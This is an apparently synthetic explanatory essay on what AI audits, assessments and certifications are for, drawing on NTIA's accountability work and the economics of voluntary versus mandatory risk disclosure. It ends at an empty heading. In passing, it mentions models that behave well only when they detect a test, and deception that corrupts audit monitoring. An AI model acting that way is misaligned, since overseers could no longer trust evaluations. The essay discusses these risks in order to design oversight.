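# What AI audits, assessments and certifications are for, and when disclosure should be mandatory

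## What audits, assessments and certifications of AI are for

In April 2023 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, asked the public what AI certifications, audits and assessments are for. This was the first of 34 questions in its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023). New York City had already passed a law requiring bias audits of some hiring software, and the European Union was drafting rules that would require certain high-risk AI tools to be checked before release. NTIA noted that regulators and scholars were using the words "audit" and "assessment" without standard definitions.

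AI audits, assessments and certifications are accountability mechanisms, meaning procedures that produce evidence about an AI system or its developer that others can act on. To see how they differ, suppose a company sells hospitals a program that reads and ranks job applications.

An assessment is a review of the program's risks or effects, often by the organisation that builds or uses it. The vendor's staff might list the groups that bad rankings could hurt, test for such rankings and record what they plan to fix. An audit checks the program against stated criteria and reports a conclusion, for instance on whether it shortlists women at close to the rate for men. A certification is a formal statement by a certifying body that the program, or the company, meets a standard. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), NTIA's report on the replies it received, treats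 an independent evaluation as a prerequisite for any certificate. A certificate in effect gives an audit's conclusion in a form short enough for a sales brochure, but omits most of the reasoning.

These terms don't specify who does the work. The vendor can review its own program, using either the team that wrote it or a separate one. A customer can also review it, as when a hospital tests the program on its own past applicants before signing a contract. A third-party review is done by someone who is neither the organisation under review nor its customer. Some third parties work without the vendor's help, submitting made-up applications and checking the results (a "black box" audit). Others get substantial access to the model and the company's processes (a "white box" audit).

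Each reviewer knows different things about the same program. The vendor can inspect the code, but if it trained the program on a hospital's data, it may not know how the hospital collected them. The hospital knows how its recruiters use the rankings, perhaps in ways the vendor never intended. A third party has less stake in the result but may have access to very little. NTIA worried about this division of knowledge because an auditor has to decide whose data, model and decisions the audit covers.

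### Criteria, evidence, conclusion and level of assurance

An audit can use the four-fifths rule, a long-standing rule of thumb in US employment law, as a criterion. Under this rule, each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If a hiring program shortlists 60 of 200 men and 42 of 200 women, the rates are 30% and 21%. The ratio is 0.70, so the auditor reports that the program fails.

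The evidence in this invented case is a record of 400 rankings. An auditor who runs the program herself, on applications she picked, deserves more belief than one who trusts the vendor's spreadsheet, even if both write the same conclusion. A newly built program may have no such record, since nobody has used it to hire anyone yet.

The criterion matters just as much. A program that drew its shortlist by lottery would pass the four-fifths rule in any large sample but would be useless for choosing nurses. This is the simplest case of false assurance, which is confidence created by a check that is too narrow, too weak or not independent enough to justify it. The concern applies to real hiring software. NTIA cited an audit by Alene Rhea and colleagues, who concluded that personality tests used in automated hiring cannot count as valid, a more basic flaw than bias and one that a check for bias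 alone would miss.

A check's level of assurance is how much confidence it supports. Accountants distinguish "reasonable" assurance, which is high, from "limited" assurance, which is lower. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. It separates verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or analyses a system's properties. An audit, as the paper defines it, is a systematic assessment that can involve both. The paper proposes four levels of assurance and gives its own loose cost estimates, which it says have "very high uncertainty".

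| Level | Typical length | What reviewers work from | What can still escape them | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to the model, a few internal papers, the company's own statements | Gaps between paperwork and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Deeper access, internal records, staff interviews, reruns of some company tests | Faults in whatever nobody sampled; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
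| 3, high | Several years | Full access to models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by separate teams | Wholly new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. They acknowledge that level 1 would not qualify as an audit under the standards of some other fields. Readers therefore learn little from the word "audit" in a press release unless they know the level. A clean result after three weeks of queries means that the reviewers found nothing glaring in one system, and it provides almost no evidence about a model the company uses only in-house.

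### Five purposes

The simplest reason to check the hiring program is to find its faults before it rejects a good nurse. For this purpose, access to the system matters more than independence from the vendor. The vendor's engineers can rerun the model overnight, and the most important reader of their findings is a manager who can delay the release. In 2024, Goodman judged internal evaluations more mature than independent ones. She also reported a warning from BSA, a software trade association, that forcing companies to publish internal reviews would make them look less hard for faults. BSA has an obvious interest in opposing such a rule, but its reasoning is sound, because few engineers will write a candid list of defects if they expect a hostile lawyer to read it.

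A developer's own staff also miss problems. Brundage and colleagues point to groupthink and to pressure on safety teams to approve a model in time for its launch. They note that government testers in Britain and the United States have found safety problems in AI models that developers then fixed before release. Outsiders can therefore do this work too, and they can report their findings privately.

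Once the vendor advertises that its program satisfies the four-fifths rule, the purpose of an audit is to verify that claim. The vendor profits if the claim is confirmed, so a third party should do the checking. Christo Wilson and colleagues did this for a real candidate-screening tool, in a cooperative audit that NTIA cited. Such an audit is mainly for the people to whom the vendor made the claim, so if the claim was public, the verdict should be too. NTIA's *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024) adds that auditing claims is practical because a claim usually admits a yes or a no, and consumer-protection law already provides remedies against false ones. The weakness is that the vendor chooses what to claim, so it can invite an audit on bias and not mention whether the rankings predict anything.

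In a check of legal compliance, the criteria come from the law. One version, known in Europe as conformity assessment, is the procedure by which a maker or an outside body shows that a product meets legal requirements. The reviewer needs credentials that a regulator will accept. The regulator must see the result, but the public may never see it. A 2021 bill in the District of Columbia, for example, would have required companies to share audits of certain algorithms with the district's attorney general. Applying legal criteria still takes judgement. How much difference between groups amounts to unlawful discrimination is a question of norms, which a statistician cannot settle. As NTIA observed, the answer depends on the law and customs of each field, such as employment, housing or credit.

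Buyers need audits that let them compare products. A hospital choosing among three ranking programs needs the same test run on all three, with results in the same format. It could run the test itself, but then every hospital would repeat the work, and small hospitals lack the staff. Brundage and colleagues argue that one shared audit avoids this problem. It also protects vendors who pay for safety work from careless rivals who make similar claims while spending less. Buyers comparing products may read only the certificate or a comparable score.

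The arrangement depends on a common standard, which AI mostly lacks. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing whole AI systems, sets three conditions for calling something an audit: independent auditors, systematic adherence to a standard or certification, and evaluation of the system as a whole. Fewer than 5% of the studies in the review refer to an established standard or certification. More than 66% of the audits are concepts or proposals, so the 5% figure describes a young research field better than it describes commercial practice. Still, without a common standard, two hospitals with certificates from different certifiers could not safely compare them. A market that serves buyers also does little for applicants, because they are not party to the sale and a hospital might prefer the fastest program to the fairest.

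Finally, a review can supply grounds for sanctions such as a fine, an award of damages or a cancelled contract. The vendor will contest such a finding, so the reviewer needs independence, a documented method and enough access to rule out the vendor's obvious excuses. The vendor needs a fair chance to correct errors of fact. Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification. The review's readers include a regulator or a court, and also the rejected applicant, who needs to know the ranking exists before she can complain about it.

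Using assessments for punishment makes it harder to find faults, because engineers will write less candid reviews if they expect them to be used in court. One workable arrangement is to keep the internal assessment private and have an independent auditor test it and report a conclusion. This fits Goodman's description of self-assessments as often the starting point for independent evaluations.

### Outside trust or internal change

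NTIA's second question was whether these checks are useful mostly for promoting trust among outsiders or for changing how organisations work, and how the answer might affect policy. The agency eventually concluded that they do both. Several commenters said the same, including the accounting firm Ernst & Young, which sells assurance services and so has a commercial interest in that answer.

The design of a review depends on whether it is meant to bring about internal change or earn outside trust. A review meant for internal change should start early, recur often and reach someone who can stop the project. Publishing it is optional and sometimes harmful. According to Goodman, the effect of internal evaluation depends on how staff communicate it inside the organisation and how much management cares. Neither is easy to legislate. A review meant to earn outside trust needs, above all, independence,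 a stated scope and a conclusion that laypeople can follow. For this reason, *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) replaces the word "audit" with "assurance". "Audit" suggests an inspection after something has gone wrong, while "assurance" suggests steady improvement that a company might volunteer for.

That distinction is useful but probably too simple. A vendor that expects an independent audit has a reason to fix its program beforehand. Brundage and colleagues suggest this may happen, but they don't measure it. Audits with weak criteria can also misrepresent a system's performance or risks, which Goodman calls "audit-washing". Outsiders then trust the company more even though nothing inside it has changed. A company that wants only that trust has a reason to prefer an undemanding audit, because it is easier to pass.

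NTIA's material could not show which effect is stronger. NTIA had more than 1,440 comments, about 1,250 from individuals and about 175 from organisations or people writing on their behalf. Industry accounted for roughly 48% of the organisational group, advocacy nonprofits for 37% and research bodies for 15%. Comments like these are much weaker evidence of what audits do than of what interested parties expect from them.

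### The accountability chain

The central idea in NTIA's 2024 work is that no single measure produces accountability. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024) states that disclosure, which means giving information to the public or a regulator, does not make a developer accountable on its own. Goodman describes a chain in which documentation, disclosures and access to the system provide information, and independent evaluation turns that information into findings. Consequences then follow through liability, regulation or the market.

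The vendor of the hiring program might keep records of its training data and of every ranking. An auditor could then use them to calculate selection rates and test whether high-ranked applicants turn out to be good nurses. In response to the findings, a hospital might drop the program, a regulator might order changes, or a rejected applicant might sue. The auditor couldn't run these tests without the records, and the hospital couldn't interpret the records without the auditor. If nobody can act on the findings, the vendor can file the report and keep selling the program.

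The model is useful for predicting where a scheme will fail, and it explains why NTIA also asked whether accountability practices can have meaningful impact without legal standards and enforceable limits on risk. It doesn't specify how strong each link has to be. Market pressure might be enough when buyers bear the harm themselves, but it seems much less likely to work when job applicants do.

NTIA (2024) urged federal agencies, in a fact sheet issued with its report, to require independent audits and regulatory inspections of high-risk AI systems, such as those with a high risk of harming rights or safety. The full recommendation, as Goodman gives it, is softer. Agencies should require independent evaluations "as needed", and high-risk systems should "in some circumstances" face mandatory evaluation or certification, in some cases both before and after release. This softer version better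 represents the agency's view. Under it, risk depends on how and where people use a system, so a model that ranks nurses could need an audit while the same model suggesting recipes would not.

Goodman also records the case against a mandate, meaning a legal duty to verify, disclose or do both. Critics said that there were no accepted standards, that qualified auditors were scarce and that the costs would hit small companies hardest. Some wanted the law to require internal impact assessments of high-risk systems but leave independent audits voluntary. Another objection was that requiring a licence before release would protect large incumbents from new competitors. Supporters of a mandate replied that voluntary schemes give companies little reason to invite a demanding auditor, and that shared standards and help with compliance could lower costs. The shortage of standards is a serious objection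 to an immediate, general mandate, but a weak one to compulsory checks of specific claims, because the company has already supplied the criterion.

### Verifying, publishing and paying

Verification and publication are separate decisions, though debates about "transparency" often treat them as one. A vendor could publish its own selection rates without having anyone check them, or it could have an auditor confirm them and send the report only to a regulator. NTIA noted that audits may be public or have limited circulation.

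Brundage and colleagues argue that publication alone cannot justify trust in the most capable AI systems, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. Details of how safeguards work, for instance, could help someone break them. They propose full reports for boards, executives and in some cases regulators, with a summary or redacted version for everyone else. The public version should still give the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusion and the reasoning. Without the scope and the level of assurance, readers of the hiring audit could not tell whether the auditor had examined the system for a year or spent an afternoon reviewing the vendor's spreadsheet.

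Policymakers therefore have to decide three things about each AI risk. The first is whether it warrants formal verification, and at what level, given how serious an error would be and who would be harmed. The second is what to publish and what to show only to a regulator, a buyer or the company's board. The third is who starts the check and who pays for it.

NTIA asked what audits cost and who should pay for them. The US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre put an audit at hundreds of thousands of dollars, while another group called the cost modest compared with developing the system. Both can be right, since a fee that a large developer would barely notice could bankrupt a start-up. Who pays also affects the result. Some commenters warned NTIA's principal author, Goodman, that auditors can become captive to the companies that pay them, and suggested other sources of funding. In the hiring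 case, the vendor can most easily commission an audit and has the most to gain from a lenient one. Applicants would benefit from a strict audit but have no practical way to order one.

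## Economic theory: when companies disclose risks unprompted and when they do not

A legal duty to disclose risks would be pointless if companies disclosed them anyway. Economists have a serious argument that companies will, so the case for a mandate depends on when that argument fails.

The argument addresses an older problem, described by the economist George Akerlof in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). A used car's owner knows its condition, but buyers don't, so they will pay no more than the average car is worth to them. At that price the owners of the best cars keep them, so the average car on sale gets worse and the price falls again. Suppose owners value their cars at anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and buyers value each car at 1.5 times as much. At a price *p*, only owners who value their cars at less than *p* will sell. Those cars are worth *p*/2 to their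 owners on average, and therefore 0.75*p* to buyers, so nobody will buy at any price. The market collapses even though buyers value every car more than its owner does.

The developer of an unusually safe AI model has a similar problem. If customers can't tell its model from a careless rival's, it can't charge extra for safety and has little reason to pay for it. But the developer may be able to prove that its model is safer.

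### Why silence looks bad

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses boxes of apples to explain the effect of proof. A box holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can't lie about it, though he can be vague. If he says "at least six", a buyer should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty. The seller foresees this, so he states the true number. Grossman shows that this holds even for a monopolist who will never meet the customer again.

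Suppose there are many AI developers, their safety quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and customers pay $1 for each point of quality they expect. If every developer is silent, customers expect the average and each developer sells at $50. Any developer above 50 gains by publishing proof of its quality. The silent ones now average 25, so those above 25 publish too, and the average of those still silent falls to 12.5. This continues until only the worst developer is silent, and customers can infer its quality from its silence. Economists call this unraveling. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman facing a buyer who suspects that anything he withholds is unfavourable.

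Credible disclosure costs money, however. Let *c* be that cost, such as an auditor's fee, and let *t* be the quality at which a developer gains equally from publishing and staying silent. A developer of quality *t* earns *t* − *c* by publishing. The silent developers range in quality from 0 to *t* and average *t*/2, so it earns *t*/2 by staying silent. The two are equal when *t* = 2*c*. If *c* is 10, developers above 20 publish, while those below 20 stay silent and sell at a price of 10. In their survey *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) trace this threshold to Grossman and Hart (1980) and Jovanovic (1982).

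Jovanovic showed that a law requiring every developer to publish is wasteful if cost is the only reason some stay silent. In the example, the average price is 50 whether anyone publishes or not, because good developers gain exactly what bad ones lose. Voluntary publication costs the industry 8 per developer on average, and making the bottom fifth publish as well would raise that to 10. The spending is useful only if it changes behaviour. Dranove and Jin mention customers who choose products that suit them better, sellers who improve and bad sellers who leave the market. A gap in public information is therefore a weak reason for a mandate unless someone would act differently once it closed.

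### Where the argument fails for AI

Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind full unraveling. One is that quality has a single, well-defined dimension. AI safety has more than one, since a model can resist misuse well and still discriminate unfairly between job applicants. The most problematic assumptions, though, concern verification, attention, what the company knows and who suffers the harm.

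Grossman's result covers claims that a third party can check for almost nothing, such as the weight of a diamond. It doesn't cover a doctor's claim to be the best in the world at treating ulcers, because nobody can say what "best" means. "Our model is safe" is too vague for the same reason. A claim that the model refused 97% of the requests in a named test is easier to check, but the checker needs access to the same version of the model and some assurance that the developer didn't train it on the test. Brundage and colleagues estimate that their lowest level of audit would cost at least $300,000, which gives an idea of *c* in practice. In the example, raising *c* from 10 to 30 raises the cutoff from 20 to 60.

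When quality is too costly to verify, Grossman's alternative is a warranty against visible failure. For example, a buyer can't inspect how well a car was built but can see when it breaks down. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) reports a similar practice among AI service providers, which have offered customers unlimited indemnities to keep up their sales. These indemnities protect only the customers.

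Customers also have to notice silence and distrust it, and in laboratory experiments people often trust it too much. Dranove and Jin give the example of restaurants, which usually didn't publish their hygiene reports until regulation required it. Milgrom considers a buyer who has time for only some of the salesman's data, so the salesman reports his most favourable results. The buyer isn't fooled, because she assumes that the missing results are no better than the worst one she has seen, but she learns much less than she would from the whole set. A developer that ran 200 safety tests and put eight of them in a launch announcement would be doing the same as Milgrom's salesman, though its readers might be less suspicious than Milgrom's buyer.

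Unraveling also requires customers to know that the company has the evidence. Milgrom's proof assumes that the buyer can verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know." Outsiders can rarely verify such a statement from an AI developer. If a developer publishes nothing about whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, it may have run the test and gotten bad results, or it may never have run the test.

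Developers with poor results can profit from this ambiguity. Suppose the same developers can publish for free, but only half have tested their models and the other half can't. Customers can't tell which are which. A silent developer then sells at about 41, because the untested developers, who average 50, raise the price for everyone who is silent. A developer that tested and scored 30 therefore gains 11 by staying silent. Silence still lowers the price a developer can get, but not by enough to make every tested developer disclose.

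Some companies keep quiet to protect their industry. Dranove and Jin cite cigarette makers, who were all reluctant to discuss long-term harm, even if their own brand was less harmful than others, because discussing it would have reduced demand for every brand. They also note that a firm with a good score today may fear having to publish a worse one later. Both motives seem plausible for AI developers, whose products resemble each other and change every few months.

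### Harm to people outside the sale

So far customers have paid the full value of every point of safety. But the hospital buys the hiring program, and the rejected nurse suffers from its errors. Suppose customers bear only a share *s* of the harm and so pay only *s* per point. A developer at the cutoff *t* then earns *st* − *c* by publishing and *st*/2 by staying silent, so the cutoff rises to 2*c*/*s*. If *c* is 10, the cutoff is 20 when *s* is 1 and 40 when *s* is 0.5. When *s* is 0.2, it reaches 100 and nobody gains by disclosing.

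The customers in this version are attentive and perfectly rational but have too little at stake, so a clearer report or a better label wouldn't help. For a model that might help someone release a pathogen, *s* could be far below 0.2, because nearly all the victims would have had no part in the sale. Economists call such harm to third parties an externality, and it is a much better reason for a mandate than customers' ignorance.

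By the same arithmetic, some worthwhile improvements won't be made even if publication is compulsory. Keep *s* at 0.2 and consider a developer that could raise its quality from 20 to 80. If disclosure is voluntary, it won't make the improvement, because publishing it would leave the developer with 16 − 10 = 6, while silence earns it 10. If disclosure is compulsory, the improvement raises its price from 4 to 16, so it will spend up to 12 to make it. But the improvement is worth 60 once the benefit to outsiders is included. The developer will refuse any improvement costing between 12 and 60, even though everyone can read its safety record. Someone has to act for the outsiders, such as a court that awards damages or a regulator that sets a minimum standard. The accountability chain that Goodman describes also implies that publication without consequences will change only the behaviour that costs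 developers least to change.

Tomei and colleagues are more hopeful about markets. They argue that insurers, investors and large buyers would reward safer AI companies if disclosures were standardized. In their account, an investor takes the expected return on an AI project and subtracts a penalty for its variability. They acknowledge that this expected return is private and omits harm to outsiders unless someone deliberately adds it. A safer company therefore gets cheaper capital only to the extent that accidents would have cost the company itself money. Better disclosure helps investors estimate that cost but doesn't increase it. Tomei and colleagues don't claim that markets alone can protect society.

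*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how much safety companies will provide because of the costs they themselves bear. In the model, one company supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a customer-service chatbot. The supplier first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each agency then bargains with the supplier over a fee, can add its own safety training, and competes for customers. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, its agency suffers reputational damage or fines.

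Tsoy finds that the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit, because each wants lower accident costs than its rivals. The supplier may spend too little, because its training benefits every agency at once, but bargaining with them one at a time earns it only part of that benefit. The agencies would pay for more as a group, but this bargaining gives them no way to do so. Tougher competition doesn't reliably fix the problem, since it can shrink the agencies' profits so much that total safety spending falls.

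In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety rule never lowers total investment, and raises it if the minimum is above what the market would have provided. A rule that is too strict cuts profits, and agencies may then give up the technology or the supplier may leave the market. In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, with one supplier and one firm, weak rules backfired. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model treating safety costs more simply and not modelling competition and bargaining directly. Both results are theoretical, so legislators shouldn't put much weight on the disagreement.

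Tsoy's encouraging results also depend on accidents being expensive for the agencies. The analysis leaves out catastrophic risks, doesn't directly count harm to consumers in its main measure of welfare, and assumes perfect enforcement through a well-designed audit and sufficiently large fines. It is therefore most useful for bad advice and offensive replies, where customers complain and the agency notices.

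### The dispute over securities law

Lawyers debated the same question about company shares in the 1980s. In *Mandatory Disclosure and the Protection of Investors* (1984), Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel doubted that compulsory disclosure added much to a ban on fraud. Investors pay less for shares in a secretive company, so its founders have good reason to publish accounts and hire auditors. They took one exception seriously, which is that a company's disclosures also help investors judge its rivals, and the company can't charge for that.

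John Coffee's reply, *Market Failure and the Economic Case for a Mandatory Disclosure System* (1984), put more weight on such benefits to others. Research on companies is useful to many people who don't pay for it, so the market produces too little. Rival analysts also waste effort finding the same facts, which a compulsory filing could supply once. Coffee also doubted that managers always want what shareholders want. For instance, managers who hope to buy the company themselves would prefer to keep good news quiet until after the purchase.

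Anat Admati and Paul Pfleiderer modeled the spillover in *Forcing Firms to Talk* (2000). In their model, the values of different companies move together, so news about one tells investors something about the rest. Each company weighs only its own costs and benefits when deciding what to disclose, and the result is often inefficient for the companies as a group. But requiring a minimum level of precision sometimes raised welfare and sometimes lowered it, as did subsidizing disclosure.

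The effects of securities law are an empirical question, but the economic theory of disclosure applies fairly well to AI. Easterbrook and Fischel's reasoning works when the people who lack information can respond by paying less. That includes a hospital buying software, and perhaps an investor in the vendor, but not a member of the public whom the software harms. Spillovers are also large. If one developer discovers that its model behaves well only when it detects a test, every other developer should look for the same fault, but the developer that found it pays for the work and suffers the bad publicity. This is a reason to require that developer to tell other developers and a regulator, but not necessarily the public.

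### What publication costs

The most awkward objection to compulsory disclosure is BSA's, that companies would look less hard for faults. In the earlier example, where half the developers can test their models, suppose a test costs 5. If developers may hide bad results, a test is worth about 17 to them, because a high score raises their price and they can hide a low one, so they test. If they must publish all results, a tested developer sells at its true score, which averages 50. An untested developer also sells at 50, because customers know that a developer that publishes nothing has no results. Testing then costs 5 without raising the average price, so nobody tests and the mandate produces no information.

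Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, analyse a less extreme version. Their firms set prices after learning about the risk, so the knowledge has some commercial value even if they must publish it. Some firms therefore keep testing under a mandate, but fewer than would under voluntary disclosure. Either rule can be better for society, because a mandate makes better use of what firms already know, while voluntary disclosure leads them to learn more. Voluntary disclosure is better if the extra good news is worth more than the bad news firms suppress and the additional testing isn't too expensive.

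Shavell's earlier paper, *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), is more favourable to mandates. It found that voluntary disclosure gives people too much reason to gather information, and that mandatory disclosure by sellers is socially desirable. The two results differ over whether sellers would test too much or too little without a mandate. Testing is wasteful if it only moves money from one seller to another, but a test showing that a model can help an amateur make a weapon gives people something to act on. A badly drafted mandate would do real harm if it discouraged such tests.

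One remedy is to make the test compulsory as well. Polinsky and Shavell agree that a disclosure mandate would be desirable if the government could regulate testing perfectly, but they think regulators know too little to do that. They point out that US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test for resistance to flame but not for the toxicity of the smoke. AI regulators would also have to deal with tests that can become obsolete within a year.

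Polinsky and Shavell's conclusions stay essentially the same if courts hold companies liable only for carelessness. Under strict liability, where a company pays for harm however careful it was, voluntary and mandatory disclosure become equivalent. Customers expect full compensation, so they don't need to know the risk, and the company includes the expected cost of that harm in its price. This holds only if the company can pay. No AI developer could compensate the victims of a pandemic, so strict liability can't replace disclosure for the largest risks.

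Publication can also give away trade secrets. Tomei and colleagues suggest following drug companies, which describe their trial methods and regulatory progress without revealing proprietary formulas. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a patent protects a drug even after competitors learn what is in it, whereas a developer may have only secrecy to protect a training method. Tomei and colleagues also suggest letting an auditor examine the system in confidence and report a conclusion, which seems better. They want lighter duties for small firms, citing research in which a 200% rise in compliance costs turns a start-up's operating margin from 13% to −7%.

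Dangerous details are a different problem because publishing them can harm outsiders. A company that ignores harm to outsiders has too little reason to publish its risks, and it may also be careless about what it does publish. A rule modelled on the redacted summaries that Brundage and colleagues propose could address both problems.

Mandatory disclosure can also distort how organizations do their work. Dranove and Jin describe hospital report cards that encouraged doctors and hospitals to avoid the sickest patients. They also cite a model in which firms that must disclose one aspect of quality invest in it and cut back on the others.

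### Certifiers and the companies that pay them

A trusted intermediary might help with many of these problems by inspecting the product and telling customers what they need to know, but it has its own interests. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, found that in a range of settings a monopoly certifier earns the most by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard, and that it can still keep much of the gain from trade.

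Suppose, as before, that quality is evenly spread and customers value every point, and that testing costs the certifier nothing. If the certifier publishes exact scores, its fee acts as the disclosure cost, so only developers who score above twice the fee will buy. The most profitable fee is then 25, which half the developers pay, so the certifier earns an average of 12.5 per developer. Alternatively, it could give the same certificate to everyone who scores at least zero and charge just under 50. Customers assume the worst of any product without a certificate, so an uncertified product sells for nothing and a certified one for 50, and every developer pays. The certifier earns nearly four times as much, but customers learn nothing about quality because every product has the same certificate.

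The certificate in this example is accurate, and it is valuable because anyone without one falls under suspicion. Lizzeri also shows that competition among certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2022) finds the same conflict between profit and information. The design that maximises the certifier's profit leaves some sellers untested and the market only partly informed. A regulator who wanted transparency would choose a less precise test that left the market better informed.

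Certifiers may have reasons other than greed to issue vague certificates. Harbaugh and Rasmusen argue in *Coarse Grades* that pass/fail grades can inform the public better than exact ones when participation is voluntary, because a middling producer will apply for a pass but not for a published score of 55. Their American examples are the voluntary Energy Star label, which shows only that a product meets a standard, and the EnergyGuide label, which is compulsory on large appliances and gives the actual energy use and expected cost. If buyers of AI systems need exact figures to compare products, disclosure will probably have to be mandatory.

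An auditor is tempted to be lenient when the company under review can hire and fire it. Suppose a client brings an auditor $500,000 of profit a year and would stay for six years, so an adverse report puts $3 million at risk. If a lenient report has a 2% chance of being exposed, exposure must cost the auditor more than $150 million for honesty to pay. A large accounting firm's reputation might be worth that much, but a young AI testing company's almost certainly isn't.

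Pollrich and Wagner (2013), in *Opacity and Honest Certification*, study the related danger that producers bribe a certifier. They observe that Lizzeri's nearly empty certificate avoids this danger because producers have no reason to bribe a certifier who reveals nothing. But such a certificate also gives them no reason to improve, and certificates informative enough to reward good work make it worthwhile to bribe the certifier for a false one.

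Stahl and Strausz (2017) find two drawbacks to making customers pay for certification, which seems the natural remedy for leniency. First, a missing certificate shows only that nobody ordered one, whereas when sellers pay, it suggests that the seller has something to hide. Second, a certifier who sells to buyers has a reason to keep the market opaque, while one who sells to sellers doesn't. But leniency comes mostly from who chooses the auditor rather than who pays, so a company could pay for its audit while a regulator or a random draw picked the auditor. Economists have since tried this arrangement in the field.

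### When compliance pays

A mandate changes behaviour only if breaking it costs more than obeying it. Since Gary Becker's work on crime in the 1960s, economists have written the condition as *p* × *F* > *C*, where *p* is the probability of detection, *F* the penalty and *C* the cost of complying. If a set of safety tests costs $2 million and a regulator would catch 5% of the companies that skip them, the penalty has to exceed $40 million. If the law caps the penalty at $10 million, the regulator has to catch more than 20% of the companies that skip the tests.

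For an AI developer, *C* can be much larger than the cost of the tests, because it includes any revenue lost by launching later than a rival. Raising *F* above what the company can pay adds no deterrence. If inspectors sometimes accuse companies that complied, *p* is only how much breaking the rule raises the chance of punishment. Audits mainly raise *p*. Without audits, regulators enforcing a disclosure law rely on whistleblowers and luck to find out what a company left out.

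*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to the right to have personal data deleted. An operator that receives deletion requests should also remove the data's influence from any model it has trained, a process called machine unlearning. Thorough unlearning makes the model less accurate, so the operator is tempted to do it badly. An auditor runs *m* statistical tests, and if the model fails any, the operator pays a fine and has to redo the unlearning. In the paper's formula, the chance of detection is 1 − e^(−*m*ε), where ε measures how much influence the operator leaves behind. With ε at 0.1, one test catches the operator about 10% of the time and ten tests about 63%. More tests and higher fines both improve compliance, but each increase helps less than the last.

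Lin and colleagues then ask whether the auditor should announce the number of tests in advance. If she keeps it secret, her choice can't influence the operator, so she picks the number that brings in the most fines after costs. Announcing it lets her steer the operator. They prove that announcing always makes the auditor better off, and conclude that regulators should reconsider undisclosed auditing.

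That recommendation needs care because the auditor in the model values revenue from fines as well as compliance. If she cares enough about revenue, she announces fewer tests than she would have run in secret, and the operator deletes less thoroughly. The auditor gains overall because she spends less on inspections and collects more in fines, but the people who asked for deletion are worse off. An auditor who puts more weight on compliance doesn't do this. Whether a regulator's budget depends on the fines it collects could therefore matter more than whether it announces its plans.

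The model also assumes that each test is independent of the others and that the auditor knows how deletion affects the accuracy of the operator's model. Lin and colleagues report that announcing raised the auditor's payoff by up to 2,549%, compared with an auditor who ignores the operator's reactions. That result comes from simulations calibrated on a digit-recognition model with 7,850 parameters, so it doesn't indicate how large the gain would be in auditing a large developer. Their auditor announces only how many tests she will run, so a regulator could publish its inspection rate and still keep the dates and test questions secret.

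## Controlled experiments on disclosure, labels and auditors

In theory, voluntary disclosure works because customers assume the worst of a seller who stays silent. Laboratory experiments can test whether customers do this, because the experimenters know what the seller is hiding.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested voluntary disclosure with a simple game. A sender had private information and chose whether to reveal it, and a receiver then acted on the message or the silence. The experimenters also asked the players about their beliefs. Senders disclosed good news, as the theory predicts, but they withheld bad news, and many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence.

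A made-up version of the game shows how the two habits reinforce each other. Suppose the sender holds a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and wants the receiver to guess high, while the receiver wants to guess accurately. If receivers guess 1 when the sender is silent, every sender with a 2 or more gains by disclosing the number. If they guess 2.5, senders with a 1 or a 2 do better by staying silent. The hidden numbers then average 1.5, so receivers guess a full point too high on average. If receivers kept seeing the true numbers afterwards, they could lower their guess to 1.5. Senders with a 2 would then disclose, and only those with a 1 would stay silent.

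Feedback is therefore important. Jin and colleagues found that receivers who got no repeated feedback trusted silent senders too much. Receivers mostly acted on their stated beliefs, so the excess trust came from mistaken beliefs about those senders. Senders predicted receivers' behaviour accurately on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those predictions. An AI developer with a sales department can probably predict its customers' behaviour at least as well.

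Some AI customers get very little feedback. A hospital that buys a program to rank job applicants may never learn that the program rejected good nurses, because the hospital never sees them work. The seller's silence about such a fault could look harmless for years, so the experiment most strongly supports compulsory disclosure where customers can't observe the fault themselves.

### A market for AI systems of hidden quality

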